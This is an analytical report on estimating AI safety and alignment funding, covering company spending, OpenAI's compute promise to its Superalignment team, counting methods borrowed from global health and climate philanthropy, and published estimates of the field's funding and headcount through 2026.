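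Spending at the other companies is harder to update. Anthropic accounted for about half of the 2023 total, based on the midpoint of each range. If it still does, the total would be about $260 million before adding more computing or pay in shares. Any method that scales up old teams may be unreliable, though. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that the number of OpenAI staff focused on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16 while the company was growing quickly.

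### Work that improves both safety and the product

All of these figures depend on which employees count as safety staff, and the hardest to classify are those whose work also improves the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model using people's judgements of which answers are better. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it partly to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down as rules, but it also proved very valuable commercially. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from a model more than 100 times larger that was trained without it.

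The main reason to include this work is that it helps a model do what its users intend, which fits the definition of alignment research. Another reason is that excluding methods once they become profitable would make measured alignment spending fall every time the research succeeded. The grant seekers' guide lists human feedback among the AI companies' contributions to safety.

However, companies would pay for most of this training anyway, because customers don't want a model that ignores their instructions. A total that included every such training run would mainly track the growth of the AI business. The method also depends on people being able to judge the answers, so it can reward a model for answers that only look right, and it is less useful for systems whose work people cannot check. A total dominated by routine training would reveal little about how much money goes to those harder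 problems.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on human feedback in a year. Of that, $10 million goes to research into new methods and how they fail, and $90 million goes to applying established methods to its products. Without any concern for safety, it would have spent $85 million.

| What counts as alignment spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Everything that makes the model follow people's intentions | $100 million |
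| The extra amount the company spent because of safety | $15 million |
| Research on new methods and their failures | $10 million |

The $15 million is the best measure of what the company gives up for safety, but it depends on the $85 million figure, which nobody outside the company could know and its managers might not know either. Counting only the research seems more practical, because a company can identify it by team or project. Reporting the cost of routine training on a separate line would let readers who prefer the wider definition add it.

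The same problem arises with interpretability research that helps engineers find bugs, and with filters that stop a model from helping criminals. Some safety costs are lost revenue rather than expenses. Fried reports that 5 to 7 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules, which works out to $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. If Anthropic cut off all these customers, it would lose that revenue, but none of its expense lines would rise. Safety would not be the only reason to cut them off, because some outside experts think many of them were querying Claude to train competing models.

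### Promises that outsiders can check

Companies sometimes make public promises about safety spending, but these are usually hard to verify. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team for this called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its computing budget had never come close to 20 percent. The sources were anonymous, but their account fits Leike's.

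Published figures could not have shown whether OpenAI kept its promise, because the company did not say how much computing it had secured by July 2023 or how it would spread the 20 percent over the four years. Either equal yearly amounts or a large amount in the final year would have been consistent with the promise.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing OpenAI had secured when it made the promise. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units in July 2023, enough for one year, so the promise was worth 20 units. According to Josh You, OpenAI's spending on computing has been growing about threefold a year. If its use of computing grew at the same rate, the four years would look like this.

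| Year of the promise | Computing used | The alignment team's share, if it gets 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 5% |
| Second | 300 | 1.7% |
| Third | 900 | 0.6% |
| Fourth | 2,700 | 0.2% |

Over the whole period, the 20 units would be 0.5 percent of the computing used. OpenAI could have given the team no computing for three years and still kept its promise by giving it 0.7 percent of the fourth year's computing. The real base may have been larger, since "secured" could include computing contracted for several years ahead.

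The fourth year ends in July 2027, so OpenAI could still say it has met the target by counting alignment work done by its other teams. To be convincing, it would have to publish the figure the target was calculated from and explain which work it was counting. A promise of a fixed number of chip-hours each year, with an outside auditor, would be much easier to check.

Grants to outside researchers are more transparent than internal spending because the recipients have records too. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million of grants for technical research on AI safety, open to academics, students, nonprofits and independent researchers. Eric Schmidt supplied part of the money, so OpenAI's own contribution was less than $10 million. OpenAI's other outside funding includes £5.6 million for Britain's Alignment Project and a share of the Frontier Model Forum's fund. These grants are weak evidence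 about its internal budget, since a company could increase its outside grants while cutting its own team.

### Safety as a percentage of AI spending

People often say that safety receives 1 or 2 percent of AI spending, or less. Checking such a claim requires a figure for safety spending that specifies which work counts and whether computing is included, and a spending total for the same organisations over the same period. Safety's share of research spending shows how a company divides its research effort, while its share of total costs shows how much of the company's money goes to safety.

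The next table uses the baseline for Anthropic, so the 180 safety staff and their share of computing are still guesses. Total costs are annualized from the first nine months of 2026 and exclude the $2 billion for matching donations.

| Numerator | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 180 safety staff | 5,300 employees | 3.4% |
| Safety staff, overhead and computing, $640 million | Total costs, $43 billion | 1.5% |
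| Safety staff and overhead, $130 million | Total costs, $43 billion | 0.3% |
| Safety staff and overhead, $130 million | Future computing and lease commitments, $895 billion | 0.01% |

The last row is a poor comparison because it divides one year's spending by contracts that run as far as 2045. The reported total of Anthropic's commitments has also changed. The leaked draft listed $518 billion, a reader of the October filing counted $637 billion, and the November amendment gave $895 billion, including leases that had not yet started. Some of the contracts could also end early. Anthropic could pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing through 2029, but either company can cancel with 90 days' notice.

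Another common mistake is to compare charitable grants with companies' spending. Coefficient Giving's $157 million of technical safety grants in 2025 equals about 2 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing that year. That percentage is not the share of Anthropic's spending that went to safety, because the grants paid for work outside Anthropic and the calculation leaves out the company's spending on its own safety teams. Counting Anthropic's $2 billion charge for matching donations as safety spending could overstate the total. The charge is about 15 times the baseline estimate of the company's safety spending, but the money could go to charities unrelated to AI.

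Calculating safety's share of spending across the whole industry requires a total that counts each cost only once. If Google buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, the cost can appear in both Google's capital spending and Anthropic's computing expenses. This overlap is difficult to remove because, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Anthropic's two largest computing deals, with Google and Amazon, appear in those suppliers' filings only as part of larger totals. Leaving it in would make safety's share look too small, even if the estimate of safety spending were accurate.

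## How funding is counted in global health and climate philanthropy

Drug companies seldom publish what they spend on research into one disease, much as AI companies seldom publish what they spend on safety. But many drug companies, along with governments and foundations, report their spending to G-FINDER, a yearly survey of research on malaria, tuberculosis and other diseases that mainly affect poorer countries. G-FINDER publishes company spending only as combined totals, to keep each company's figures confidential.

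Since G-FINDER began in 2007, its staff have had to deal with most of the problems that make alignment funding totals hard to compare. The ClimateWorks Foundation, a US nonprofit, makes a similar yearly estimate for climate philanthropy. That estimate involves more guesswork because much of the money comes from individuals.

### Who G-FINDER asks and what it includes

The G-FINDER survey goes to more than 900 organisations in about 60 countries, according to Policy Cures Research's *Introduction to the G-FINDER project*. Most are funders, but research institutes, companies and organisations that pass money on also receive it. Because the 900 figure counts invitations rather than replies, the share of funding that respondents account for is a better measure of coverage. Those who answered the survey for 2019 had supplied nearly 96 percent of the previous year's funding, according to Policy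 Cures Research (2021).

That test makes sense because a few funders supply most of the money. The US National Institutes of Health, the drug industry and the Gates Foundation supplied 77 percent of the $4.17 billion total for 2023, according to *Smart Decisions* (2025) by Impact Global Health (formerly Policy Cures Research). PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa* (2026) reports that funding fell by nearly $97 million in 2024. Subtracting that gives about $4.07 billion, but the total in 2024 prices is probably a little higher.

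The survey covers a disease only if it mainly affects poorer countries, needs new products, and has a market too small for companies to develop those products unaided. The survey's staff apply the same tests to each type of product, so they can include a disease but exclude one of its products. For example, they stopped counting dengue vaccines after 2012 because commercial funding for them had grown strongly.

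An alignment survey faces the same choice about whether to keep counting training with human feedback once companies will pay for it. Dropping such work seems reasonable for G-FINDER, which aims to track research that the market neglects. An alignment survey could choose differently, but it would need to publish its choice and the date it took effect.

G-FINDER excludes advocacy, health programmes, routine disease surveillance and general capacity building. A similar rule for alignment would exclude most policy work and field-building. G-FINDER counts core funding for organisations that focus on neglected diseases, but puts it in a separate category with research that serves several diseases, so nobody has to estimate how much of a general grant went to malaria. That category came to $649 million in 2023, or 16 percent of the total. Under such a rule, general support for the Center for AI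 Safety would go in a separate category, and general support for RAND would not count because RAND does not focus on alignment.

Counting neglected-disease funding separately also avoids greatly overstating its decline. Funding for all global health research fell from $14.3 billion in 2021 to just over $8 billion in 2024, mainly because emergency money for COVID-19 ran out. Neglected-disease funding fell by only about a tenth over the same period.

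### Payments and money passed on

G-FINDER counts what funders paid during their financial year. This avoids counting all of a five-year commitment in its first year, but annual payments can also mislead. Japan's government pays the GHIT Fund, which supports research on new medicines, on a two-year cycle. It paid $21 million in 2021, about $5 million in 2022 and $24 million in 2023. Averaging each pair of consecutive years gives $13 million and then about $15 million, which reflects Japan's level of support much more accurately.

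A funder's multi-year commitments can help explain why it paid little in a given year. Anderson (2026), in *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers*, reports that Germany's research ministry is dividing €50 million among five nonprofit drug developers over six years. That averages €8.3 million a year, but the ministry paid such developers only $4 million in 2023. Australia paid nonprofit developers nothing that year because it was between funding rounds.

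These nonprofits, known as product development partnerships, receive money from funders and pay some of it to laboratories and companies. They received roughly $300 million in 2023, and other intermediaries received $199 million. Counting both those payments and the grants made from them could raise the total by as much as $500 million, or 12 percent. G-FINDER counts each dollar once, under the original funder, and lists the intermediaries as recipients.

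The rule suggested earlier for alignment counts money when it reaches whoever will do the work, whereas G-FINDER counts it when the original funder gives it. Either rule prevents double counting. G-FINDER's rule shows who supplied the money, and it works because intermediaries also answer the survey. Alignment has many anonymous donors and unpublished regrants, so counting money on receipt is probably more practical for now.

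### Missing answers and rising prices

Changes in who answers a survey can reverse the apparent trend in funding. In 2023, reported spending by small drug and biotechnology companies rose by 22 percent to $78 million. But the companies that had taken part in 2022 reported only $28 million, down by nearly half. The other $50 million came from companies that had not taken part in 2022, and there is no reason to think they had all just started their research.

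When survey participation changes, Impact Global Health publishes an adjusted figure next to the headline one. For the whole survey, the adjustment changes a $29 million fall into a $70 million fall. Both are under 2 percent of the total, so participation affected the figure for small companies far more than the figure for the whole field.

Missing survey answers can also look like zero spending. Small companies' recorded spending on bacterial pneumonia and meningitis fell from $22 million to zero because one of the two companies involved reported zero and the other did not take part. When trials of a dengue treatment continued under a new sponsor that did not answer the survey, recorded spending fell by 88 percent. Similarly, when Redwood transferred its shared office to Constellation, a survey that Constellation did not answer would have recorded a drop in spending.

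Inflation distorts funding trends more in a field that grows slowly. Neglected-disease funding rose by a little under 4 percent in 2023 before adjusting for inflation, and fell by less than 1 percent after. The distortion is much larger over several years. DNDi's *G-Finder Report* (2020) gives the 2018 total as $4 billion, which is about $4.8 billion in 2023 prices. Comparing the unadjusted figure with the 2023 total would suggest that funding grew by 4 percent, when it fell by 13 percent after inflation.

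Adjusting for inflation makes little difference to alignment funding figures so far because the funding has grown so fast. With inflation of 3 percent, the 3.4-fold increase in Coefficient Giving's technical grants in 2025 would be 3.3-fold in real terms.

Even an accurately measured change in funding may be random variation. Impact Global Health fitted a statistical model to past totals. The model forecast that funding would rise in 2024 and 2025, but it fell in 2024. The model fitted total funding better than vaccine funding, probably because a total combines more separate decisions, whose ups and downs partly cancel out. Alignment funding depends on far fewer decisions, so one year's change is even weaker evidence of the trend.

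### ClimateWorks' range

ClimateWorks publishes a range for total giving to climate mitigation, which means cutting emissions or otherwise limiting warming. The figures, all as first published, come from Beasley (2023) for 2022, Newswire's *Climate Giving Surges 20% in 2023, Outpaces Growth in Global Philanthropy* (2025) for 2023, and ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* for 2024.

| Year | Low estimate | High estimate | Growth in low estimate | Growth in high estimate |
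|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $7.8 billion | $12.8 billion | | |
| 2023 | $9.3 billion | $15.8 billion | 19% | 23% |
| 2024 | $11.7 billion | $18.4 billion | 26% | 16% |

Most of the uncertainty is about how much individuals give. Helen Mountford, who runs ClimateWorks, told the Packard Foundation that foundations gave $6 billion in 2024. The estimate for individual giving, much of which never appears in a public record, must therefore be between $5.7 billion and $12.4 billion, or about one to two times the foundations' share.

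The ranges for neighbouring years overlap a good deal, so they don't prove that giving rose. If ClimateWorks makes similar errors each year, though, its growth rates are more reliable than its levels. Its estimate that climate received about 2.1 percent of world giving in 2024, passing 2 percent for the first time, is less reliable because it depends on the level. If world giving was still near the $811 billion that Beasley reports for 2022, the range for climate's share would be 1.4 to 2.3 percent, so the share may not have passed 2 percent.

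An alignment estimate could use a range in the same way, but using the climate ratio would be a mistake because climate has many more donors. A few AI company employees could, within a year, change the share of alignment funding that comes from individuals.

ClimateWorks also revises its figures for earlier years. *Funding trends 2024* (Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues, 2024) treats giving for adaptation, which helps people cope with a changing climate, separately from giving for mitigation. In an analysis that year, ClimateWorks estimated foundation funding for adaptation at $600 million to $700 million in 2023. In a more detailed analysis, ClimateWorks (2025) raised the 2023 estimate to at least $790 million and put 2024 funding at $870 million.

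The revised figures show growth of about 10 percent from 2023 to 2024. Comparing the new figure for 2024 with the middle of the old range for 2023 would give 34 percent, but most of that apparent growth would come from better data. The same mistake is easy to make with Coefficient Giving's database, because its past totals also change.

Counting this carefully takes time. *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026) presented the 2024 figures in June 2026. An alignment survey on that schedule would end in 2024, when Coefficient Giving's wider AI total was $168 million, and would miss the later rise to more than $1 billion. It would also need a quick provisional estimate, clearly labelled as one.

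### Good Ventures under the OECD's headings

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collects figures on foundations' giving for international development. Its profile of the Good Ventures Foundation for 2024 shows $203.4 million of funding, including $155.5 million for health and population, $7 million for work across several sectors and $5 million for production sectors. There is no category for AI or alignment research.

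Adding a category would not help much, because the profile covers only cross-border funding for development. It leaves out a grant from Good Ventures to a laboratory in Berkeley. A grant to a British laboratory crosses a border but is hardly development aid. So even the $72.4 million for universities, research institutes and think tanks does not show how much the foundation gives to AI research.

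The two sources also show opposite trends. The OECD reports a fall of 36.5 percent in 2024 after inflation, while the foundation's tax returns show cash disbursements rising by 12 percent in the year to June 2024. The periods differ by six months, but the difference in scope probably matters more.

### When the coding changes

The way funding is coded can change the total. CGAP, a research group that studies access to financial services in poorer countries, used to count private funding by adding up investment funds that specialised in microfinance. For 2021, it examined the investments of all funds that invest for social impact and counted only the relevant ones. CGAP (2023) puts private funding at $23 billion under the new method, while the old method apparently gave $16 billion.

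That is a 44 percent increase, although the amount of money did not change. Adding $45 billion of public funding gives totals of $61 billion and $68 billion, an increase of only 11 percent for the whole field. CGAP (2024) warns against comparing the new estimates with those in earlier editions.

CGAP switched from classifying organisations to classifying individual investments. The distinction matters for alignment because counting only specialist recipients in Good Ventures' tax return missed 61 percent of the money whose stated purpose was alignment or AI safety.

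CGAP also generally leaves out finance for medium-sized and larger businesses, partly because such large deals would distort the trend. A similar rule would not suit a count of alignment funding, because it would exclude Resolution's $160 million, one of the field's main sources of new research money. Showing the total with and without the largest grants would be better.

Some funding is hard to classify with a simple yes or no. In *The Climate Finance Files Methodology*, the anti-poverty campaign ONE counts a project in full if climate is its main aim and at 40 percent if climate is a significant but secondary aim. Applying the same rule to Good Ventures' return for the year to June 2023 would count the $12.9 million of technical research in full and $3.7 million of the Center for AI Safety's $9.2 million, for a total of $16.6 million.

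The 40 percent weight is a convention, and it can distort the total when a grant's purpose is unknown. Applying it to grants to RAND, the Horizon Institute and CSET would add another $22.6 million, more than everything else in the total. A general support grant to RAND is not evidence that alignment was a significant aim, so it should not be counted at 40 percent.

### Rules that could apply to alignment

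Coefficient Giving has helped pay for similar counts in other fields. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it recommended $1.55 million over three years for Impact Global Health. That averages about $517,000 a year, a third of 1 percent of its technical AI safety grants in 2025. Beasley also lists it among ClimateWorks' funders. In AI alignment, the largest funders would be paying for a count of their own grants, which is awkward. The Gates Foundation already does this with G-FINDER, which it pays for while supplying 83 percent of philanthropic funding for neglected-disease research. Publishing the rules and the list of participants, as Policy Cures Research (2023) did, would make it easier for outsiders to check the results.

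The following rules would improve the published estimates of alignment funding, though most of them need information that funders don't now provide.

1. Classify each grant by its purpose, and put general support on its own line. Funders would have to describe every grant clearly enough for an outsider to classify it, and split those that pay for both research and field-building.
2. Count payments, with commitments shown separately. This requires the date and amount of each instalment. Grant databases usually give only the full award.
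3. Count each dollar once. Regranting funds would have to report where their money came from and how much they passed on, and donors would have to identify gifts made through donor-advised funds.
4. Measure growth among organisations that answered in both years. Funders would need to reply every year, even if only to report zero.
5. Show undisclosed giving as a range, apart from the documented total. Large private donors or their advisers could supply figures in confidence. Without them the range would be little more than a guess.
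6. Recalculate earlier years whenever a definition changes. Funders would have to keep dated copies of their databases and mark any grants they had moved or revised.
7. Combine AI companies' safety spending into one figure. The companies would first have to agree on which staff and computing to include. They would also need enough participants, because if only two reported, each could subtract its own spending and find the other's.

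## Published estimates of the field's size and growth

AI safety has no yearly funding survey like G-FINDER, so published totals for the field come mostly from blog posts. An early one, republished by AI Impacts in 2017, added up organisations' spending. *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, estimated AI funding for 2019. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, Stephen McAleese's guide for grant seekers used in earlier sections, added up grants from databases for 2014 to 2024 and listed an estimate for 2020 from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Manifund's bulletin covers 2025 and 2026.

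| Estimate | Published | Year covered | Scope | Data | Stage of money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | February 2017 | 2017 | Groups explicitly working on risks from superintelligence, including company teams | Budgets, grant lists, conversations | Spending (forecast) | $9 million |
| 80,000 Hours | August 2021, calculated in early 2020 | 2019 | Effective altruist money for AI risk | Open Philanthropy's database and a guess for other donors | Commitments, averaged over three years | $40 million |
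| Ord | 2020 | 2020 | Reducing AI risk | Not given in the guide | Not given in the guide | $10–50 million |
| McAleese | January 2025 | 2024 | Safety of advanced AI, outside companies | Grant databases and announcements | Mostly commitments | $111 million |
| Manifund | 2026 | 2025 | AI safety, including policy and field-building | Databases, announcements and guesses | Mostly commitments | About $550 million |
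| Manifund | Summer 2026 | 2026 | The same | Targets and half-year figures | Expected giving | About $1.8 billion |

Funding probably grew much less between 2017 and 2025 than the sixtyfold increase in the table, because the estimates differ in scope and in the stage at which they count the money.

### How the totals were put together

The 2017 estimate is the only one meant to count money at the time the work was done. Its author used nonprofits' budgets, and for companies guessed how many researchers worked on safety and assumed that each cost $300,000 a year. Google DeepMind had three or four safety researchers at the end of 2016. The same method gave $1.75 million for 2014 and $6.6 million for 2016, but the 2017 figure was a forecast made in February. It depended on guesses about how fast new research centres would hire, which the author had not checked with the centres. A chart in the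 same post shows $10.5 million for 2017, partly because it adds a $1 million guess for an organisation that teaches rationality.

80,000 Hours averaged Open Philanthropy's grants for 2017 to 2019 because the funder often made grants lasting three years or more and its yearly totals varied widely. This was a good decision, since a single year could have been misleading. An early version of McAleese's series has $43 million for 2017, $4 million for 2018 and $64 million for 2019. Those figures average $37 million, close to the $40 million estimate. The least certain part of the estimate is the money from other donors. 80,000 Hours guessed that all other donors gave $30 million a year to long-term causes and movement building, then divided that amount among causes "based on my impressions."

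McAleese's figures depend on what funders had published when he looked and on his judgement of which grants were relevant. He also counted more funders for 2024 than for 2023. His 2023 figures cover Open Philanthropy, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund, which together gave $80.3 million that year and $80.8 million in 2024. His 2024 total of $111 million also includes the National Science Foundation, OpenAI's grants to outside researchers, the Future of Life Institute and some smaller sources. Nearly all of the apparent 39 percent increase therefore comes from adding funders.

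Manifund's bulletin has the widest coverage but relies the most on guesswork. Its 2025 total consists of $400 million from Coefficient Giving, $60 million from Longview, $35 million from SFF, $30 million from Macroscopic, $10 million each from Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and $6 million from Manifund itself. Manifund warns that some money may be counted in more than one row but doesn't expect this to change the overall picture. That seems right for 2025, because Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three-quarters of the total.

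Some rows also include money for other causes. The $35 million for SFF is its whole 2025 round, of which about 86 percent went to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* arrives at that share, which matches the count given earlier, by averaging a minimum and a maximum. The minimum includes only grants to organisations that clearly work mainly on AI, and the maximum adds the full grant to any organisation that works on AI and something else.

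The 2026 column is much less reliable. Manifund's summer estimate for Longview was $350 million, based on a running total on Longview's website that rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. Manifund doubled the $177 million increase to cover the whole year. But Longview says it directed more than $60 million in 2025 alone, which would leave less than $29 million of the $89 million for the previous seven years combined. That is possible, but the website may have been out of date in December, in which case some of the increase was money directed in 2025 and doubling it would overstate the 2026 total. A later version of the bulletin lowers the Longview estimate to $200 million.

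### A forecast for 2024, checked twice

A reader of McAleese's guide forecast a 2024 total of $189 million. The table compares that forecast with McAleese's count, before and after two corrections. One replaces his figure for Open Philanthropy with the $168 million that Coefficient Giving disclosed in September 2026. The other replaces his figure for SFF's main round with the roughly $33 million for AI across all three of SFF's 2024 lists. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

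| Source | Reader's forecast | McAleese's count | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 80 | 63.6 | 168 |
| Jaan Tallinn and SFF | 20 | 13.2 | 33 |
| Future of Life Institute | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| National Science Foundation | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI's grants and the Frontier Model Forum's fund | Not included | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| UK taskforce | 20 | Not included | Not included |
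| AI companies' own teams | 30 | Not included | Not included |
| Other | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 189 | 111.2 | 235.4 |

In January 2025 the forecast looked 70 percent too high. Compared with the corrected count, it is 20 percent too low, even though it includes $50 million for companies and the UK government that the corrected count excludes. Without that $50 million, it is about 40 percent too low.

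The largest overestimate was for the Future of Life Institute. The reader assumed that it would spend its cryptocurrency fortune evenly over ten years. Another reader correctly doubted that it would give away anything close to $30 million in 2024. The institute's tax return for that year shows $7.5 million in grants for all causes.

Correcting only the Open Philanthropy figure raises McAleese's total to $215.6 million. That correction uses the funder's wider figure of $168 million, and using its $46 million for technical grants instead lowers the total to $93.6 million. Funders outside the companies appear to have committed somewhere between $95 million and $235 million in 2024, and most of that gap comes from different choices about what to count.

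### Growth from 2017 to 2024

Dividing McAleese's 2024 total by the 2017 forecast gives twelvefold growth. Other comparisons over roughly the same period give very different answers.

| Comparison | Start | End | Growth | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published totals, 2017 and 2024 | $9.1 million | $111.2 million | 12-fold | 43% |
| The same, with Open Philanthropy's later figure for 2024 | $9.1 million | $215.6 million | 24-fold | 57% |
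| Main funds' grant databases, 2017 and 2024 | $43.2 million | $80.8 million | 1.9-fold | 9% |
| Main funds' databases, averages for 2017–2019 and 2022–2024 | $37.1 million | $82.7 million | 2.2-fold | 17% |

The two figures for 2017 differ almost fivefold. The lower one is a forecast of a year's spending, while the higher one is a total of grants counted in full, including a three-year, $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy made that grant after the forecast came out. It is also debatable whether the grant belongs in a count of AI safety funding, because OpenAI was mainly building AI systems.

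The last row handles multi-year grants best, because a large grant has less effect on a three-year average. It excludes the FTX Future Fund, which paid only part of what it announced. But it probably understates growth, because Open Philanthropy has disclosed a broader total for 2024 and nothing similar for 2017 to 2019. If the later years need a larger correction than the earlier ones, growth was faster than 17 percent a year.

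The grant databases show funding roughly doubling. The twelvefold figure compares a narrow count of spending with a wider count of commitments. The amount of work probably grew by much more than the databases suggest, since the groups in the 2017 estimate were tiny, but there is no 2024 spending estimate comparable to the 2017 one.

### Growth from 2024 to 2025

The published totals rose fivefold in one year, from $111 million to about $551 million. This time the sources are detailed enough to break down the increase.

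| Reason for the increase | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's own wider total rose from $168 million to $351 million | +183 |
| SFF's main round gave more to AI, and Manifund grew | +21 |
| McAleese's 2024 figure for Coefficient Giving was lower than its own wider total | +104 |
| Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving was higher than its own wider total | +49 |
| Manifund counted SFF's grants for other causes | +6 |
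| Manifund included funders that McAleese had left out | +110 |
| McAleese included funders that Manifund left out | −33 |
| Total | +440 |

The first two rows show growth at the same funders, measured the same way in both years. Together they account for $204 million, or 46 percent of the increase. The $104 million in the next row comes partly from late disclosure and partly from a difference in scope.

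Some of the $110 million from extra funders is also growth. Longview's $60 million was more than double its 2024 figure, so at least $30 million of it was new. Counting that $30 million would bring real growth to a little over half of the total increase.

Giving by the three funders that can be compared directly rose 2.1-fold, from $183 million to $387 million. This is the best available estimate of how fast commitments grew in 2025, though Coefficient Giving accounts for nearly all of the increase.

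Late data can also reverse a trend. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) first found that effective altruist grantmaking had been falling steadily since 2022, but some of its conclusions changed when its author added more data. McAleese's original figures likewise gave the false impression that the three main AI safety funders gave about the same in 2024 as in 2023.

Multi-year grants make the growth in available money harder to estimate. If Coefficient Giving's grants last two years, as assumed earlier, the money available in 2025 depends on grants made as far back as 2023, and the money available in 2024 on grants made as far back as 2022. McAleese's figures are $73 million for 2022 and $46 million for 2023. Without adjusting those figures, the money available for work rose 2.2-fold, from $83 million in 2024 to $183 million in 2025. But if he missed the same proportion of grants in those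 years as in 2024, it rose only 1.3-fold, from $151 million to $202 million.

The commitments grew 2.1-fold under either assumption, but the amount of work that earlier grants were already funding depends on which assumption is right. The funder could settle this by publishing its wider totals for 2022 and 2023.

### Counting people instead of money

Counting people avoids some of these problems, because a headcount includes only people already working in the field. In 2022 McAleese estimated that 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on AI safety, 300 on technical research and 100 on policy, governance and similar work. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the total at 1,100, with 600 technical and 500 non-technical.

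He used Google's Gemini Deep Research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. The technical list has 70 entries, from the UK AI Security Institute with 50 people to several one-person projects.

EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* reports that the field tripled from 2022 to 2025. As with money, part of this growth comes from a longer list, since the newer list includes many organisations that already existed in 2022. The newer list gives each organisation's founding date, so readers can work out how many people it implies for 2022.

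| | 2022, as first estimated | 2022, from the newer list | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 386 | 604 |
| Non-technical | 100 | 294 | 489 |
| Total | 400 | 680 | 1,093 |

The middle column assumes that every organisation already had its 2025 staff in 2022. This is certainly wrong for fast-growing ones such as Anthropic, so 680 is too high for the organisations on the list. The original 400 is probably too low. Growth over the three years was therefore between 1.6-fold and 2.7-fold. The non-technical side seems to have grown fivefold, but may not have doubled.

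An older count also makes 400 look low. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 430 highly engaged members of the effective altruism movement were working on AI in 2019. That figure comes from self-reported survey answers, so it may include people McAleese would not have counted. Still, a growing field is unlikely to have had fewer people three years later.

Readers of the 2025 analysis pointed out both undercounts and overcounts. One from the Center for Human-Compatible AI said the list counted 10 people there, when about 18 were doing technical safety work. The same reader thought the list missed many Chinese groups, "responsible AI" programmes at US universities, and academics who work on safety outside organisations that use the label. A reader from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said the list counted 25 people there, though perhaps only a quarter of the centre's work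 was relevant.

The estimate probably misses more people than it counts by mistake. In *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese suspected that academic work had grown faster than new organisations, which would make the true number much higher. Another reader noticed that each new version raised the numbers for past years, and guessed that the current total should be 50 to 100 percent higher, or 1,650 to 2,200 people.

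Estimates of the size of company teams are particularly uncertain because the companies don't publish the numbers that would settle them. The list has 110 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people at most.

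### Money per person

Dividing funding by people is a quick test of whether the two kinds of estimate fit together.

| Funding | People | Funding per person |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, as announced: $119 million | 400 | $298,000 |
| 2025, Manifund's rows: $551 million | 1,093 | $504,000 |
| 2025, the same | 847, without staff at the four companies or at UK, EU and US public bodies | $651,000 |
| 2025, with Coefficient Giving's grants spread over two years: $334–353 million | 847 | $395,000–417,000 |

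Based on the first two rows, funding per person appears to have risen by more than two-thirds in three years. The comparison is poor, though, because the headcount includes staff at Anthropic and the EU's AI Office, who aren't paid from grants. Removing them raises funding per person further, but then spreading the largest funder's grants over time lowers it to about $400,000.

That ratio is plausible but high. In 2022 MIRI spent about $167,000 per employee and Redwood about $336,000. Higher salaries and bigger computing bills could explain a higher figure in 2025. An undercount of workers could also explain it, since a workforce 50 percent larger would bring the ratio down to about $270,000.

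The test would reveal a tenfold error in either estimate, but not a twofold one. It also gives little indication of how much research the money buys. AI Impacts noted that if a researcher with little funding left a nonprofit for OpenAI, measured spending on the same person's work could rise about tenfold.

### A range for 2025 and 2026

The table below gives low and high estimates of what philanthropic funders committed to AI safety in 2025 and will have committed by the end of 2026. It uses the wider definition, which includes security and field-building, because too few funders separate out technical research. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

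| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | The low figure assumes | The high figure assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351–400 | 1,000–1,140 | Its own wider total, and that it reaches $1 billion in 2026 | Manifund's count for 2025, and the same proportion of extra grants in 2026 |
| Longview | 30–60 | 100–350 | Half the money is already in other rows; the 2026 total is $200 million | No overlap; Longview keeps up its apparent pace from early 2026 |
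| SFF | 30 | 29–55 | 86% goes to AI; Coefficient Giving already counts Moskovitz's 2026 share | 86% goes to AI; Moskovitz's share is separate |
| Macroscopic | 15–30 | 50–100 | Half goes to AI safety | All of it does |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's figures | The same |
| Tactical Opportunities Fund and Manifund | 0–16 | 0–16 | All the money is in other rows | None of it is |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0–250 | Nothing counts until it lists its AI safety grants | Manifund's summer guess |
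| Astralis | Not included | 0–100 | The figure from recruitment material is unreliable | It is right, and all for AI safety |
| Lightcone Commons | Not included | 0–20 | All its donors are in other rows | None of them are |
| Total | 436–546 | 1,199–2,051 | | |

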